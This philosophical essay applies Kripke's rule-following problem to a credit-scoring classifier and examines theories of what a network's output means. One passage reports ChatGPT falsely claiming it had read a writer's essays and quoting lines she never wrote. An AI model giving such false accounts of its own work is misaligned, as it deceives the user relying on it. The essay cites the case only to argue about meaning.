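A mental image does not distinguish addition from quus either, since a picture of two heaps coming together illustrates both equally well. Kripke also considers the idea that meaning addition is a special experience, which Jones could recognise as she recognises a headache. But even if she got a particular headache whenever she meant addition, she could not work out from it whether to answer 125 or 5.

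Jones could say that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of its own kind, which can't be explained in other terms. Kripke calls this desperate, because it leaves it a mystery how a state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums. Several philosophers think he dismissed the view too quickly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian has some sympathy for it as an account of thoughts, though not of words. The view is much less attractive for SmartCredit, since few people would accept that a credit score's meaning is a basic fact that nothing about the training or the bank explains.

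Kripke's problem differs from the older problem of induction, which David Hume made famous. Hume asked what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. That question is about prediction, and waiting can settle any particular case of it. For example, we can find out whether Jones will say 125 or 5 by asking her. Kripke's sceptic already knows that she says 125, and he asks what makes that answer correct, given what she meant. Further answers from Jones wouldn't help, because he could ask the same question about each of them.

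### The argument applied to a classifier

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) states the problem for properties instead of functions. People learn what counts as a game or a regular shape from a limited series of examples, and the series alone doesn't make any one way of continuing it correct. A training set is such a series, and if the classifier is small enough, we can count the ways of continuing it.

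Suppose a bank asks applicants whether they have missed a payment in the past year, are freelancers, own their home, have savings, and use more than half of their available credit. These five yes-or-no questions allow 2⁵, or 32, kinds of applicant. For now, we can treat a property as a way of dividing the 32 kinds into those that have it and those that don't. There are 2³² such properties, a little under 4.3 billion.

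When an assessor labels one kind of applicant "high risk", half of the 4.3 billion properties fit that label. Labelling each further kind halves the number again. After 20 labels, 12 kinds of applicant remain unlabelled, and 2¹², or 4,096, properties fit all the labels. One of these is the property the assessor had in mind, if the assessor had a definite one in mind. Another is the counterpart of quus. It fits the 20 labels but counts the other 12 kinds as low risk, whatever their answers.

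The count does not help classify the next applicant. Of the 4,096 properties, 2,048 put any given unlabelled kind in the high-risk group and 2,048 leave it out. Another label would reduce the total to 2,048, but those properties would still split evenly on each of the 11 remaining unlabelled kinds. With 30 questions instead of five, there are over a billion kinds of applicant, so a bank with a million labelled files would have labelled fewer than one kind in a thousand.

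The small classifier is easier than Jones's case in one respect, because an assessor could label all 32 kinds, whereas nobody could write out every sum. But even a complete set of labels would settle only how to divide the 32 kinds. "Likely to default" and "likely to worry an assessor" could divide them in the same way and still be different properties. For example, assessors could change their minds about home owners while home owners went on repaying as before.

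The difference between prediction and correctness is also clearer here. An engineer can quickly run the trained network on all 32 kinds, leaving nothing to predict. The engineer will then know that the network rates freelancers with savings as high risk, but not whether that rating is a mistake.

### Meaning as a disposition

The most popular reply to Kripke is that he has left out what Jones would say. Jones has never been asked for 68 + 57, but she was disposed all along to answer 125, just as a glass is disposed to break even if nobody drops it. On this dispositional view, she means addition because she is disposed to give sums.

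Kripke objects first that Jones's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for these numbers, and then all her dispositions fit both functions. The natural answer is that she would give the sum if she had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke replies that we have no idea what she would do with extra brain matter, and that she might go mad. We could stipulate that she would still carry out her original intentions, but the sceptic is asking what those intentions were.

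Simon Blackburn defended the dispositional view in 1984 by comparing Jones with the glass. A glass on Earth would break on Alpha Centauri, even though no glass will ever get there. In the same way, Jones may be disposed to give the sum even for numbers she will never reach. Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing physically, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody takes this to show that she has the ability to be world champion.

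Kripke's next objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Smith regularly forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she doesn't mean addition and 28 is right. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that only her answers in normal conditions should count, when she is sober, rested and clear-headed. This deals with many slips, and Warren's description of normal conditions doesn't mention meaning, so it isn't obviously circular. Smith is a harder case because she forgets to carry even when she is sober. We could add that conditions aren't normal when someone forgets to carry, but only because we have already decided that she is trying to add.

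Kripke's third objection, which he thought was the deepest, is that what Jones means determines what she should answer, while a disposition determines only what she will answer. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning involves a "should" in any strong sense. The classifier version of the argument requires only that "high risk" is correct of some applicants and incorrect of others, so it doesn't depend on SmartCredit having an obligation to Lucie.

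For classifiers, the first of these objections is much weaker, but the second is more serious. A trained network has an output for every input it can accept, including all 32 kinds of applicant in the small example, so its dispositions pick out one division from the 4,096. But if the output means whatever property that division marks, the network is right about every applicant by definition. SmartCredit would be right about Lucie even if bad training had led it to rate applicants by the first letter of their surname.

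### Machines and their designers

Jones might try to improve on her own dispositions by building a machine that adds and saying that she means the function it computes. Kripke discusses this move in the main text and in a long footnote. He returned to it in lectures in 1984, which Burgess (2016) presents from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. The lectures criticized functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a computer program, which can run on very different hardware. Functionalists usually explained the mind by comparing it with a computer, and Kripke attacked their assumption that they knew what it was for a computer to follow a program.

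A program for multiplying is abstract and covers all numbers, but a physical machine has limited memory, wears out and sometimes goes wrong. Burgess defines a function called "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some limit larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, and gives zero above it. The outputs of any machine that we would say multiplies fit nultiplication just as well.

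The obvious response is that the machine would also give the right product for larger numbers if it didn't break down. Burgess regards Kripke's answer to this as the most important step in the argument. Physics can describe a gear that sticks or a wire that melts, but it can't establish that either is a malfunction, because a machine malfunctions only when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. The same stuck gear could be a fault if the machine is meant to run one program and a working part if it is meant to run another. We therefore need to know which program the machine is meant to run before we can decide which of its outputs are faults, but we were trying to use the outputs to identify the program. Buechner (2011) argues in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* that we must idealise a machine's behaviour to know which function it computes, but can't idealise its behaviour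 until we know the function.

In an ordinary computer, for example, an eight-bit memory cell can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. If a program adds 200 and 100 in such a cell, the total is too large to fit, and the cell holds 44, which is 300 minus 256. This would be a bug in a shop till. But a machine with identical circuits could be running a kind of encryption that relies on numbers wrapping round in this way, in which case 44 is the answer the programmers want.

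We don't notice the problem because, as Kripke put it, computers don't fall from the sky. People design them, and intend them to compute particular functions. If a calculator gives 5 for 68 + 57, we treat it as faulty because we know what its makers meant it to do. Kripke concluded that a machine's physical properties alone don't determine which function it computes. He thought functionalism failed for the same reason, since nobody designed the brain. Jones can't use the machine to explain her intentions, because she would have to appeal to those same intentions to explain what the machine computes.

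The prime-testing program that Cappelen and Dever contrast with SmartCredit is in the same position. We can tell from its few lines that "yes" is about being prime, if we read its division sign as division. The makers of the programming language intended that reading, and an actual computer running the program will fail on a number too long for its memory.

Many people who know computers find this hard to accept. When Feser (2012) explained the argument in his blog post *Kripke contra computationalism*, a former programmer replied that anyone who found a calculator on another planet could tell from its circuits whether it was an adding machine. The programmer is right that the circuits would show more than a list of past outputs could. An engineer could use them to work out what the calculator would do with any input, including inputs that make it overflow. But the engineer couldn't tell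 from the circuits whether an overflow was an error.

The computer scientist Edward Stabler gives a more careful defence in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), where he argues that the usual definition of physical computation needs only a small addition to escape the circle. His example, as described in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?* (Ramos-Díaz, 2026), is little more than a wire. Somebody sends voltage pulses in at one end, and the same number comes out at the other. The laws of physics guarantee this as long as the wire is working normally and nothing interferes. Stabler concludes that the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives, and that it does so regardless of what anyone thinks.

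Ramos-Díaz replies by supposing that the wire can carry at most 10 pulses and outputs nothing when given more. We might say that it computes identity but has a limited capacity. The inhabitants of a Twin Earth, who agree with us on all the physics but find a different function natural, might say that it perfectly computes "quidentity", which returns numbers up to 10 unchanged and gives 0 for larger ones.

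Ramos-Díaz seems to have the stronger argument here, because Stabler's condition that the wire be working normally has the same difficulty as Warren's normal conditions. Physics implies both that this wire stops at 10 pulses and that a thicker wire would carry 11, but it doesn't determine which fact we should use to describe what the wire computes. Ramos-Díaz then infers that human reasoning can't be wholly physical, since people do add and no purely physical thing determinately does. This inference is less clearly justified, because it needs the premise that nothing physical about people, including their history and their dealings with one another, could do for them what designers do for machines.

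In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), Buechner argues that the textbook definition of a computer, as a physical machine for performing physical computations, is in doubt until someone solves Kripke's problem. Kripke's claim is weaker than Putnam's later claim that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple type. Chalmers rejects Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), but Kripke could accept Chalmers's conclusion and still ask what makes a calculator an adding machine.

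Buechner mentions in a note that if people have to stipulate which function a computer computes, it is unclear which people these are and what they have to know. With a pocket calculator this hardly matters, because the maker, the shop and the customer all want it to add. SmartCredit's engineers intended the chip to multiply weights by inputs correctly, so everyone would call it a malfunction if a memory fault turned Lucie's 550 into 950. Lucie's complaint, though, is that the network as a whole gives the wrong result, even though every multiplication may have been correct. Nobody designed the function that the network computes as a whole, and Kripke's appeal to designers doesn't tell us whose purpose counts. The engineers may have wanted it to predict default, the assessors were recording their own judgments, and the bank wanted to make money.

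### Natural properties and grue

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis defends the "naive response" to the sceptic that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas someone who quadds starts to do something different. His defence requires that only some properties mark real similarities among things. Lewis calls these properties natural. Naturalness comes in degrees, and having a certain electric charge is perfectly natural. Quaddition is less natural than addition because it is "worse by a disjunction", and that makes it a less eligible thing to mean.

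On this view, how people use a word narrows down its candidate meanings, and the word means the most natural one left. People don't have to think about naturalness for this to work. Burgess compares it to a jeweller splitting a crystal. A few weak taps on a small part of the surface divide the whole stone because the crystal has planes along which it can split. Burgess is not persuaded by the view, and says he can only respond with an incredulous stare.

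The idea suits the small classifier fairly well. Most of the 4,096 properties that agree with the 20 labels are jumbles of rules, such as one for home owners with savings, another for freelancers without savings, and exceptions to both. If one of the 4,096 is reasonably natural, Lewis can say that the labels are about that one. He can even allow for a few wrong labels, as Kripke allowed for some pyrites among the gold, if a much more natural property fits 19 of the 20. He would then need a rule for how many wrong labels to accept for a given gain in naturalness, and there is no agreed rule.

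Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how hard it is to say what makes one property more natural or simpler than another. A thing is grue if it is green and the date is before 2100, or if it is blue and the date is later. Every emerald that anyone has examined was both green and grue. People expect emeralds to be green in 2100, but the record equally supports expecting them to be grue, and so blue. Kripke likened his own problem to Goodman's. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* describes this as odd, because he also called his own problem the most radical and original sceptical problem in the history of philosophy. Goodman asks which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke asks what a word means. Kripke's sceptic can still use Goodman's word, by suggesting that "green" has always meant grue.

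Goodman argued that whether green is simpler than grue depends on the language we start from. In English, grue seems more complex because its definition has two parts and mentions a date. A thing is bleen if it is blue before 2100 or green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as grue before 2100 and bleen afterwards, and would think that green had the odd change in the middle.

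The same thing happens with the columns of a table. Suppose the bank replaces the column "missed a payment" with one called "matched", which has a yes when the applicant's answers about missed payments and freelancing are the same. No information is lost, since anyone can recover the old column from "matched" and "freelancer". In the old table, "high risk if they missed a payment" is a rule about one column. In the new table it takes two, and the one-column rule is "high risk if matched". If simplicity means using few columns, then the simplest rule depends on how someone at the bank set up the spreadsheet. (Trained networks do tend to favour some functions over others, but that is a fact about what they learn and not yet about which function is correct.)

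Lewis would answer that the columns don't matter. People who have missed payments resemble one another in a way that matched people don't, since the matched include both freelancers who have missed payments and employees who never have. This is plausible, and it shows why Lewis wanted naturalness to be a feature of the world and not of our descriptions. It also meets Kripke's objection that any human standard of simplicity would itself need interpreting. Kripke also objected that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only when there is a fact for them to be about, which the sceptic denies. Lewis avoids this objection too, because in his theory naturalness is part of what makes it a fact that Jones means addition.

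Philosophers have raised other difficulties that matter more for Jones than for SmartCredit. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness covers both properties like charge and functions like addition, but the candidates for what a classifier represents are all properties, so a notion that covers only properties would be enough for SmartCredit. Others object that Jones knows immediately what she means, without considering which candidate is most natural, but nobody supposes that SmartCredit knows what its score means.

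Lewis's reply doesn't settle Lucie's question, because the properties she needs to tell apart are either both fairly natural or both fairly unnatural. Lewis suggested in 1984 that less than perfectly natural properties could be ranked by the length of their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones, which physics discovers. Nobody could write out such a definition for "likely to default" or for "likely to worry an assessor", let alone compare their lengths. Naturalness rules out the property of being high risk or one of three named people, but it doesn't settle the choice between default and the assessors' opinion. It also doesn't settle whether a word for an echidna means echidnas or mammals, which is the qua problem.

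### Agreement with other people

Kripke thought that none of these replies worked. On the answer he found in Wittgenstein, no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition, but other people are entitled to say that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be bizarre, whereas a slip in carrying would be acceptable. The practice is useful because it helps people decide whom they can deal with, as when a customer who buys 68 apples and then 57 more needs a grocer who adds as they do. Kripke concluded that nobody could have a language that was private in principle, since a person considered entirely alone has no one to agree or disagree with, and whatever seems right to them will count as right.

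SmartCredit could pass this test. If its outputs usually match the assessors' labels, and the mismatches are the kind of mistake an assessor might make, the bank is as entitled to say that SmartCredit means "high risk" as the neighbours are to say that Jones means addition. But the assessors would also have rated Lucie as high risk, whereas people who collect debts and see who pays might not. We would have to decide which group is the relevant community.

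The main objection, which Wright (1984) presses against Kripke in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, is that a community is in no better position than Jones was. People have only ever done finitely many sums, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only beyond the largest of them, and ask what makes it true that the whole community meant addition. A community can also be disposed to agree on a mistake, for example by taking a cow for a horse on a dark night.

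Kripke anticipated part of this. He denied that the right answer to a sum is by definition the one most people would give, and admitted that such a theory would have the same faults as the dispositional view. He was only describing when people may say that someone means addition. But this description relies on rules about when to say it, and Boghossian and others have argued that the sceptic can attack those rules too. For example, our rule may always have been to say "Jones means addition" when she agrees with us before 2100, and when she disagrees with us afterwards. If no fact settles what anyone means, then no fact settles whether we follow this rule or the ordinary one, and Kripke's answer lacks the standard it needs.

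Pettit gives the community a role while still holding that there are facts about meaning. He imagines creatures who, like us, come to respond alike to examples, act together, and teach one another. When two of them classify something differently, they assume that they are trying to track the same property and that at least one of them has gone wrong. This assumption makes the property something that either of them can get wrong. If one assessor rated Lucie as high risk and another rated her as low risk, they would treat it as a disagreement about Lucie and look for what had misled one of them. The labels in SmartCredit's training data contain only the category that somebody finally chose, with no record of any disagreement or search for its cause.

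## Cappelen and Dever, 2021: the property the labelled cases share, or the property the coder meant

Cappelen and Dever think that training on labelled cases can tie SmartCredit's output to a property, even though the labels don't record how people arrived at them. They develop the idea from Kripke's account of names, on which people can refer to things they know very little about. This account is attractive for a network that contains no description of creditworthiness. But Kripke wrote about people, and his account needs several changes before it applies to SmartCredit.

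### A naming without a namer

SmartCredit never takes part in anything like Kripke's baptism. It receives only lists of numbers, so it can't point at anyone, and it has no thought such as "whoever is likely to default" that could pick out a property by description. It also has no intentions, so it can't meet Kripke's condition that a learner must intend to use a name with the same reference as the person they learned it from.

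Nobody passes the words "high risk" on to the network, so it may not be able to borrow their meaning from people at the bank as someone borrows the name "Feynman" from a conversation. The label enters the training procedure as a number, say 1 for high risk and 0 for low risk. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a similar point even about systems that process text. A language model converts text into numbers before doing anything else, and engineers have trained the same kind of network on images, brain scans and proteins. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in the numbers marks them as language rather than someone's browser history or the brain activity of a fish.

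Cappelen and Dever respond that philosophers designed their theories of meaning around human beings and built in features that only humans have. They propose to abstract from those features by taking a theory that works for people, asking what each part contributes to fixing meaning, and looking for something else that could play the same role in a machine.

In their later paper on alien content, Cappelen and Dever explain this kind of reasoning with an economic example. Creatures without money or banks can't have high interest rates, but they could still have a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, so a slump in their bartering could be one, whereas a day on which they all needed haircuts could not. We can treat a baptism in the same way. A baptism connects an expression to a thing, so that later uses of the expression are about that thing, and pointing is just one way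 people make the connection.

For a classifier, training could make the connection instead. Before training, SmartCredit's outputs are arbitrary. Afterwards, its output for a new applicant depends on the labelled cases it was trained on. Cappelen and Dever propose that training against labels for high risk anchors the output to the property of being high risk. Anchoring is whatever first ties an expression or output to what it is about. SmartCredit doesn't have to perceive or intend anything for its output to be anchored.

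Cappelen and Dever use an imagined character, Alex, to show that abstraction can go too far. Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs and belongs to no community of speakers, Alex replies that rocks get their meaning from the positions of their quartz crystals instead. Cappelen and Dever reject this because the crystals can't explain why the rock should be right in some conditions and wrong in others. Training is a much better candidate for such an explanation, since it adjusts the network differently for applicants with different labels.

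A more serious worry is that the human feature they remove may be the one that fixes the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye emphasise that Kripke required an intention, and they agree with him. In one of their examples, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she said something false, because she meant the animal. They conclude that the outputs of language models, which lack such intentions, have no meaning.

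SmartCredit's output isn't ambiguous in quite this way, because the bank doesn't use it for different purposes at different times. But "high risk" could concern default, late payment or fraud. If no intention of SmartCredit's determines which, something else must, perhaps the training cases or the person who labelled them.

### Pat's mistakes and Pat's inventions

A coder is a person who labels training examples. Cappelen and Dever describe two views of what training anchors an output to.

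On the shared-property view, if the training cases labelled "high risk" share the property of being F, then training anchors the output "high risk" to being F.

On the coder-intention view, if the coder used the label "high risk" to mark cases as having property F, training anchors the output "high risk" to F.

If a coder labels real people and makes no mistakes, the output can mean high risk on both views. Cappelen and Dever use two stories about a coder called Pat to distinguish the views.

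In one story, Pat wrongly marks three people, A, B and C, as high risk. Suppose Pat marked 1,000 people as high risk in all and was right about the other 997. The 1,000 people don't share the property of being high risk, but every one of them is either high risk or one of A, B and C. On the shared-property view, training therefore anchors the output to that disjunctive property. If A applied for another loan and SmartCredit rated A as high risk, the rating would be correct even if A still wasn't high risk, because Pat's mistake would have become part of what the output means.

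This is Fodor's disjunction problem, which Landau and Keren think any theory of representation has to address. The coder-intention view avoids it because Pat meant to mark high-risk people, so the output means high risk and SmartCredit is wrong about A. Most people would agree, and a bank that discovered the three labels would correct them.

The difference doesn't affect Lucie. She isn't A, B or C, so she has the disjunctive property only if she is high risk. It could affect her if Pat's mistakes followed a pattern. Suppose Pat wrongly marked 40 reliable freelancers as high risk. All the cases would then share the property "high risk, or a freelancer", which Lucie has. They would also share "high risk, or one of these 40 people", which she may well lack. The shared-property view gives no reason to choose between them, even though, if Lucie lacks the second, SmartCredit's rating of her is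 correct on one and wrong on the other.

In the other story, Pat makes up applicants instead of using real people. Fictional applicants can't default, so they can't share the property of being high risk. They share the property that Pat thinks someone like them would be high risk. On the shared-property view, the output now means "someone Pat thinks would be high risk". SmartCredit could then be right about an applicant who was certain to repay, as long as Pat would have thought they were high risk. On the coder-intention view, the output again means "high risk", as expected, because that is what Pat was trying to mark.

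The invented applicants are a weaker objection to the shared-property view than the mistaken labels. If Pat is a good judge of credit, the invented files also share the property of describing someone who would be likely to default if they existed. A supporter of the shared-property view can say that the output is about this property, especially since SmartCredit only ever receives the numbers in a file. But the files also share the property of being judged that way by Pat, and if Pat has misjudged even one, they don't all share the more useful property of describing a likely defaulter.

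### Too many shared properties

The members of any collection share indefinitely many properties. The people Pat marked as high risk all applied for loans, live on Earth and have files that Pat has read. We need a rule for choosing among these properties before "the property that the cases share" picks one out.

The small classifier with 32 kinds of applicant shows how many properties the rule has to exclude. Suppose an assessor has labelled 20 of the kinds, eight as high risk and 12 as low risk. A property shared by the eight may or may not apply to each of the other 24 kinds, so there are 2²⁴ such properties, or about 16.8 million. One of them is simply being an applicant. Requiring the low-risk kinds to lack the property would reduce the number to 4,096, as before, but the view as stated doesn't include this requirement.

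If we borrow Kripke's "almost all" clause and anchor the output to a property that almost all of the labelled cases share, being high risk qualifies, but so does the disjunctive property. Of Pat's 1,000 people, 997 are high risk and all 1,000 have the disjunctive property. Allowing exceptions adds candidates without removing any. In the small classifier, letting a property disagree with up to one of the 20 labels raises the number of candidates from 4,096 to 86,016, because the disagreement could be with any of the 20.

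Kripke's clause works for gold because the namer is naming a substance, and "gold or pyrites" isn't one. The word "substance" rules out the disjunctive candidates before anyone counts exceptions, but nothing in a training set rules them out in this way.

We could use Lewis's natural properties and say that training anchors the output to the most natural property that almost all the high-risk cases have and almost all the others lack. This deals well with A, B and C, because a property defined by naming three people marks no real similarity. It is less decisive about the freelancers. Suppose 200 of Pat's 1,000 labels mark reliable freelancers as high risk. Being high risk then has 200 exceptions, while "high risk, or a freelancer" has none and doesn't name anybody. As we saw, naturalness also doesn't distinguish the risk of default from the tendency to worry an assessor.

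Cappelen and Dever have a further reason to be careful about preferring natural properties, because they think AI systems may sort things by categories we don't have. In their example, researchers want to know why people in a community are dying younger. They give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and it identifies a crucial factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. This factor might be an undetected disease, or something that none of our concepts fits. A rule that favoured what seems natural to us could exclude it along with Pat's disjunction. Lewis's own rule wouldn't exclude it if it marks a real similarity, but we couldn't tell whether it does just by looking at the list.

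In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund compares some of Cappelen and Dever's examples to Goodman's "grue". Eklund finds it fairly obvious that a language could have simple words for properties that seem disjunctive to us, and considers it a natural speculation that some human language does. So the oddness of "high risk, or one of A, B and C" doesn't show that a network's output can't mean it. A better reason to reject it is that Pat, the engineers and the bank would all treat the label on A as a mistake. But this reason depends on what people were trying to do, so it favours the coder-intention view.

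### Whose intention?

Although Pat is a simple case, one coder with one purpose, two of Pat's intentions conflict. Pat intends to mark the people who are high risk, and also intends to mark A, who is not high risk. The coder-intention view gives the right answer only if the general intention takes priority. This seems reasonable, since Pat would withdraw the label on learning the truth about A, but the view needs to include that priority.

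Coders often disagree. If three coders all mean "likely to default" by "high risk" and disagree only about which applicants are likely to default, they share an intention, and at least one of them is wrong about some applicants. The view that the classifier represents the property the coder meant can account for this, but it has more difficulty when the coders mean different things. Suppose one coder uses "high risk" for people who have missed payments, another for people who have borrowed heavily, and the third for people without savings. The bank trains its network on the majority verdict, so an applicant gets the label "high risk" whenever at least two of the three descriptions fit. The labels follow this rule perfectly, but none of the coders had it in mind. The shared-property view does better here because its candidates at least include "fits two or more of the descriptions".

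Some labels have no coder. A bank's computer may record a default whenever a payment is 90 days late, without anyone looking at the account. We could look instead at what was intended by the person who wrote the 90-day rule, or by the engineer who chose that database column as the label. The person who wrote the rule may have been trying to satisfy an accountant, while the engineer wanted to predict who would repay. Cappelen and Dever suggest in their later paper that programmers' intentions might replace those that an AI system lacks. If so, coders no longer matter much, and we still have to decide whose purpose counts, which Kripke's appeal to designers also left open.

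They also consider a possibility that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They suggest that the meaning of "snow is white" in GPT-3's output might depend on how the archive extracts and stores its text. They offer this as an example of how alien a theory of meaning for AI could be, and allow that we might never fully understand how it worked. Someone who said the same about the 90-day rule would need to explain why this rule is more relevant to meaning than the quartz in Alex's rock.

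A coder can also intend the right property but label the cases badly. Suppose a coder sincerely wants to mark high-risk applicants and believes that a lucky coin reveals who they are. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 are high risk. The coder tosses the coin for each applicant and labels about 500 as high risk, of whom about 50 are. That is 10 per cent, the same proportion as among the rest, so the labels contain no information about risk. On the coder-intention view, training still anchors the classifier's output to being high risk.

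That result isn't absurd. A horoscope's prediction that someone will meet a stranger on Thursday has a meaning, even though the planets have nothing to do with it. SmartCredit's output could likewise mean high risk and be no better than chance. But its meaning would then come entirely from the coder's thoughts, and the training cases would contribute nothing. The bank could have given one side of a coin the same meaning by writing "high risk" on it. If the coder's thoughts are enough for meaning, it is hard to see why Cappelen and Dever need training to anchor it.

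### Training in reverse

Cappelen and Dever say that if we inverted the weight updates during training, we should expect to invert the content of the output too. This remark causes difficulties for both views.

In the toy network from the start, one ordinary update raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.46 and brought the output closer to the label of 1. If an engineer reverses the sign of the update, the weight falls to 0.14 and the output drops from 0.6 to 0.28, away from the label. In a classifier with two categories and outputs between 0 and 1, many such steps will tend to produce "high risk" for the people whom Pat labelled low risk, and vice versa. On Cappelen and Dever's suggestion, the output "high risk" would then mean low risk.

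Neither the shared-property view nor the coder-intention view gives this result, because reversing the updates doesn't change what the labelled cases have in common or what Pat meant by the labels. Neither view mentions what the network learned. As stated, both would apply even if an engineer multiplied every update by zero, so that the network went through the whole training set without its weights changing.

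We might doubt the remark instead. Suppose a mechanic wires a fuel gauge backwards, so that the needle points to F when the tank is empty. Most drivers would say the gauge was wrong, not that F meant empty. We could say the same of SmartCredit if the words on its screen have their ordinary English meaning, however the system came to display them. Stone and Stojnić (2026) defend a view of this kind about chatbots in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They think a proper theory of human language, based on social conventions and the mechanics of producing speech, already covers chatbot sentences, so we don't need to abstract from anything or suppose that chatbots have minds.

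Stone and Stojnić argue that we need ordinary meanings even to describe how chatbots go wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it would judge them by reading them, as an editor would, and later insisted that it had read every word. It hadn't retrieved the essays, and the lines it quoted from one of them weren't Guinzburg's. These replies were false only because the words kept their usual meaning. Stone and Stojnić describe that meaning as a standard the chatbot could not meet. By the same reasoning, the reversed network would display "high risk" beside the names of safe applicants and would be wrong about nearly all of them.

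The conventions of English probably explain what the words on the screen mean, but they don't settle what Lucie asked, because none of them makes 550 a bad credit score. Stone and Stojnić deliberately leave aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by its sentences, and they think questions about language and about systems are more separate than people expect. Cappelen and Dever's remark makes sense as a claim about the system, because reversing the updates changes what leads the network to produce the output, even though the words stay the same.

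If we accept the remark, we can repair both views by adding the direction of training. An output would then be about the property shared by the cases where the updates made that output more likely, or about what the coder meant by the label on those cases. With reversed updates, these are the cases that Pat labelled low risk, so the output "high risk" means low risk. The repair works best with two categories. If a network sorts animals into ten categories and an engineer reverses its training, it will learn to answer "cat" for almost anything except a cat. Those animals have nine different labels, with no single meaning that the output "cat" could have.

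It would be a mistake to go further and say that the output means whatever the network has learned to detect, because the network would then be right about everyone. That was one of Kripke's objections to explaining meaning by dispositions. Using only the direction of training leaves room for error, but it requires little learning, since one tiny update in the right direction would fix the output's meaning as well as a million would.

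### Two conditions and two kinds of data

Each view gives a sufficient condition for what an output means, but not a necessary one, so both can apply to the same network. When Pat mislabels A, B and C, the output means "high risk, or one of A, B and C" on one view and "high risk" on the other. SmartCredit's rating of A as high risk would then be both correct and incorrect.

One could accept this and say the output has two contents, each with its own record of successes and errors. That would be of little use to a bank deciding whether to correct the rating. We could also rank the conditions, perhaps by letting the coder's intention decide whenever there is one. Adding "only if" to the coder-intention view would also remove the conflict, but then a network that learned from automatic records, with no coder, would represent nothing.

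The choice matters for SmartCredit because Cappelen and Dever describe its training in two ways, which suggest different properties. In their first chapter, it learns from scores that human assessors gave to past applicants. In the fifth, where they present the anchoring proposal, it learns from records of who actually defaulted. If the labels come from assessors, every case marked "high risk" was judged high risk by an assessor, including the cases that the assessors got wrong. Being judged high risk is therefore a strong candidate on the shared-property view, while the property on the coder-intention view is high risk itself. In a review of the book, *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, Mścisławski (2022) notes that the correctness of such a system's answers ultimately depends on what its human trainers take to be true. This fairly describes training on the assessors'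 scores. With default records, people decide what counts as a default, but the borrowers' behaviour determines who gets the label.

Default records also create a problem that is absent from both of Pat's stories, because people who default weren't necessarily a high risk. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each had a 5 per cent chance of default and another 100 each had a 40 per cent chance. We would expect about 50 defaults among the 1,000 and 40 among the 100, so more than half of the 90 people who defaulted would have been low risk. Requiring only that "almost all" the labelled cases share the property doesn't solve this, because fewer than half of them were high risk. The only relevant property they all share is having defaulted, and the output can't mean that a new applicant who has never borrowed has defaulted.

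But a network could learn a good deal about risk from these records. People in the smaller group defaulted eight times as often, and training could adjust the weights to reflect this. The information about risk is in the default rate among similar applicants, which also depends on those who repaid, rather than in something all the defaulters share. So the shared-property view seems wrong about what the network represents, at least when the labels record outcomes.

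### Criticism of the project

Reviewers of the book have mostly discussed its general approach and paid less attention to Pat. Nikhil Mahant's review identifies the book's essential premise as the claim that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human statements. The task is then to explain how they come to have the contents they seem to have. This premise gives us a reason to count "high risk, or one of A, B and C" against the shared-property view, since nobody at the bank would have guessed that the output meant that. The premise is less helpful for choosing between default and the assessors' opinion. People at the bank may never have distinguished the two, so the output doesn't clearly seem to mean one and not the other.

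Mścisławski praises the clarity of the book's arguments but complains that Cappelen and Dever never define content and leave their assumptions about what exists hidden. One is that people, unlike AI systems, are not the product of intentional design, which Mścisławski calls a very strong assumption. The missing definition matters for Pat's case. If content is only a standard for sorting correct outputs from incorrect ones, the disjunctive property is a good candidate. If content must also be something a loan officer could grasp and reason with, we could exclude many of the stranger candidates from the start.

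Mścisławski also objects that Cappelen and Dever change their tools from chapter to chapter without enough justification. They use Kripke's theory for "high risk", a theory of mental files for the name "Lucie", and a third approach to explain what makes the output apply "high risk" to Lucie. Mścisławski asks whether a tool that gives disappointing results has failed for good or needs more research. The variety itself is easier to defend, because names and predicates may well get their meanings in different ways. Cappelen and Dever later say that names, logical connectives and moral words might each need a different account.

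They go further in that paper and treat all such accounts as contingent. They say that if people ignored the causal history of names and didn't defer to experts, the arguments for externalism would fail and our words would work differently. Eklund thinks this overstates the case, because communities could differ in how their words acquire particular meanings even if no creature could mean anything without some relation to its surroundings.

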